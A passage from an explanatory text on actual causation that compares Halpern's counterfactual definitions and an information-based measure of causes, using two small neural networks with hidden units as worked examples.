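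Adding variables does not always settle whether something is a cause. Halpern shows that we can keep adding variables, without disturbing any relation in the original model, so that the answer switches between yes and no forever. This can't happen if we consider only situations that are normal enough. An added variable can then turn a cause into a non-cause, but no later addition can turn it back.

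His result uses the 2005 definition, under which x1, x2 and x3 are each a cause in the black-box model. Adding Network B's hidden units leaves only x1. If we also require normal situations, x1 is still a cause, because we can show this by comparing the case with the ordinary input (0,0,1). Under the modified definition, that requirement rules out the state we need to show that x1 is a cause by itself, so the causes go back to {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. The black box and the full graph then agree, but only because we can no longer distinguish Network A from Network B.

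Halpern and Hitchcock suggest as a rule of thumb that extra variables shouldn't change the causes unless they add a new path. Network A's hidden units lie on existing paths from the inputs to the output, while Network B's add a second path from x1, through h1 and h2. The rule works for these two networks but gives little reassurance about a large one, where almost every hidden unit adds new paths. Halpern and Hitchcock also say that we have good reason to accept a model if the answer stays the same however many variables we add, but in practice an overseer can check only a few additions.

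### Measuring causes by information

*What Caused What?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) proposes a quantitative alternative for answering questions such as which combination of synapses made a neuron fire. It starts from general requirements for causation and applies them to the change from one state of a system to another, whereas counterfactual theories have had their first successes with particular puzzle cases.

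A simple information measure shows how such an approach treats backups. It compares the probability of the output after we set some facts with its probability when we set nothing:

information = log₂ [P(y = 1 after setting X to x) / P(y = 1)].

If we take only the last step of our networks, from h1 and h2 to y, and give all four combinations of h1 and h2 equal probability, the probability that y = 1 is 3/4. In Network A on (1,1,1), h1 = 1 guarantees that y = 1 and scores log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits. The score is the same for h2 = 1 and for the two together, so adding one to the other gains nothing. In Network B, h1 = 1 again scores 0.42, but h2 = 0 lowers the probability that y = 1 to 1/2 and scores −0.58.

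The measure therefore distinguishes the two networks without freezing anything. In Network B, it identifies h1 as the cause, as Halpern's definition does. In Network A, it counts each hidden unit as a separate cause, as Beckers's definition does with the inputs, whereas Halpern's counts the pair as one cause. Albantakis and colleagues' full account has further requirements, so this calculation covers only the basic idea.

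An information measure still depends on the choice of variables. If we apply it to the black-box model, with all eight inputs equally likely, x1 = 1 scores 0.68 bits in both networks, and so does the pair x2 = 1 and x3 = 1. The scores for the hidden units also depend on treating all four combinations of h1 and h2 as equally likely, although Network B never has both on at once.
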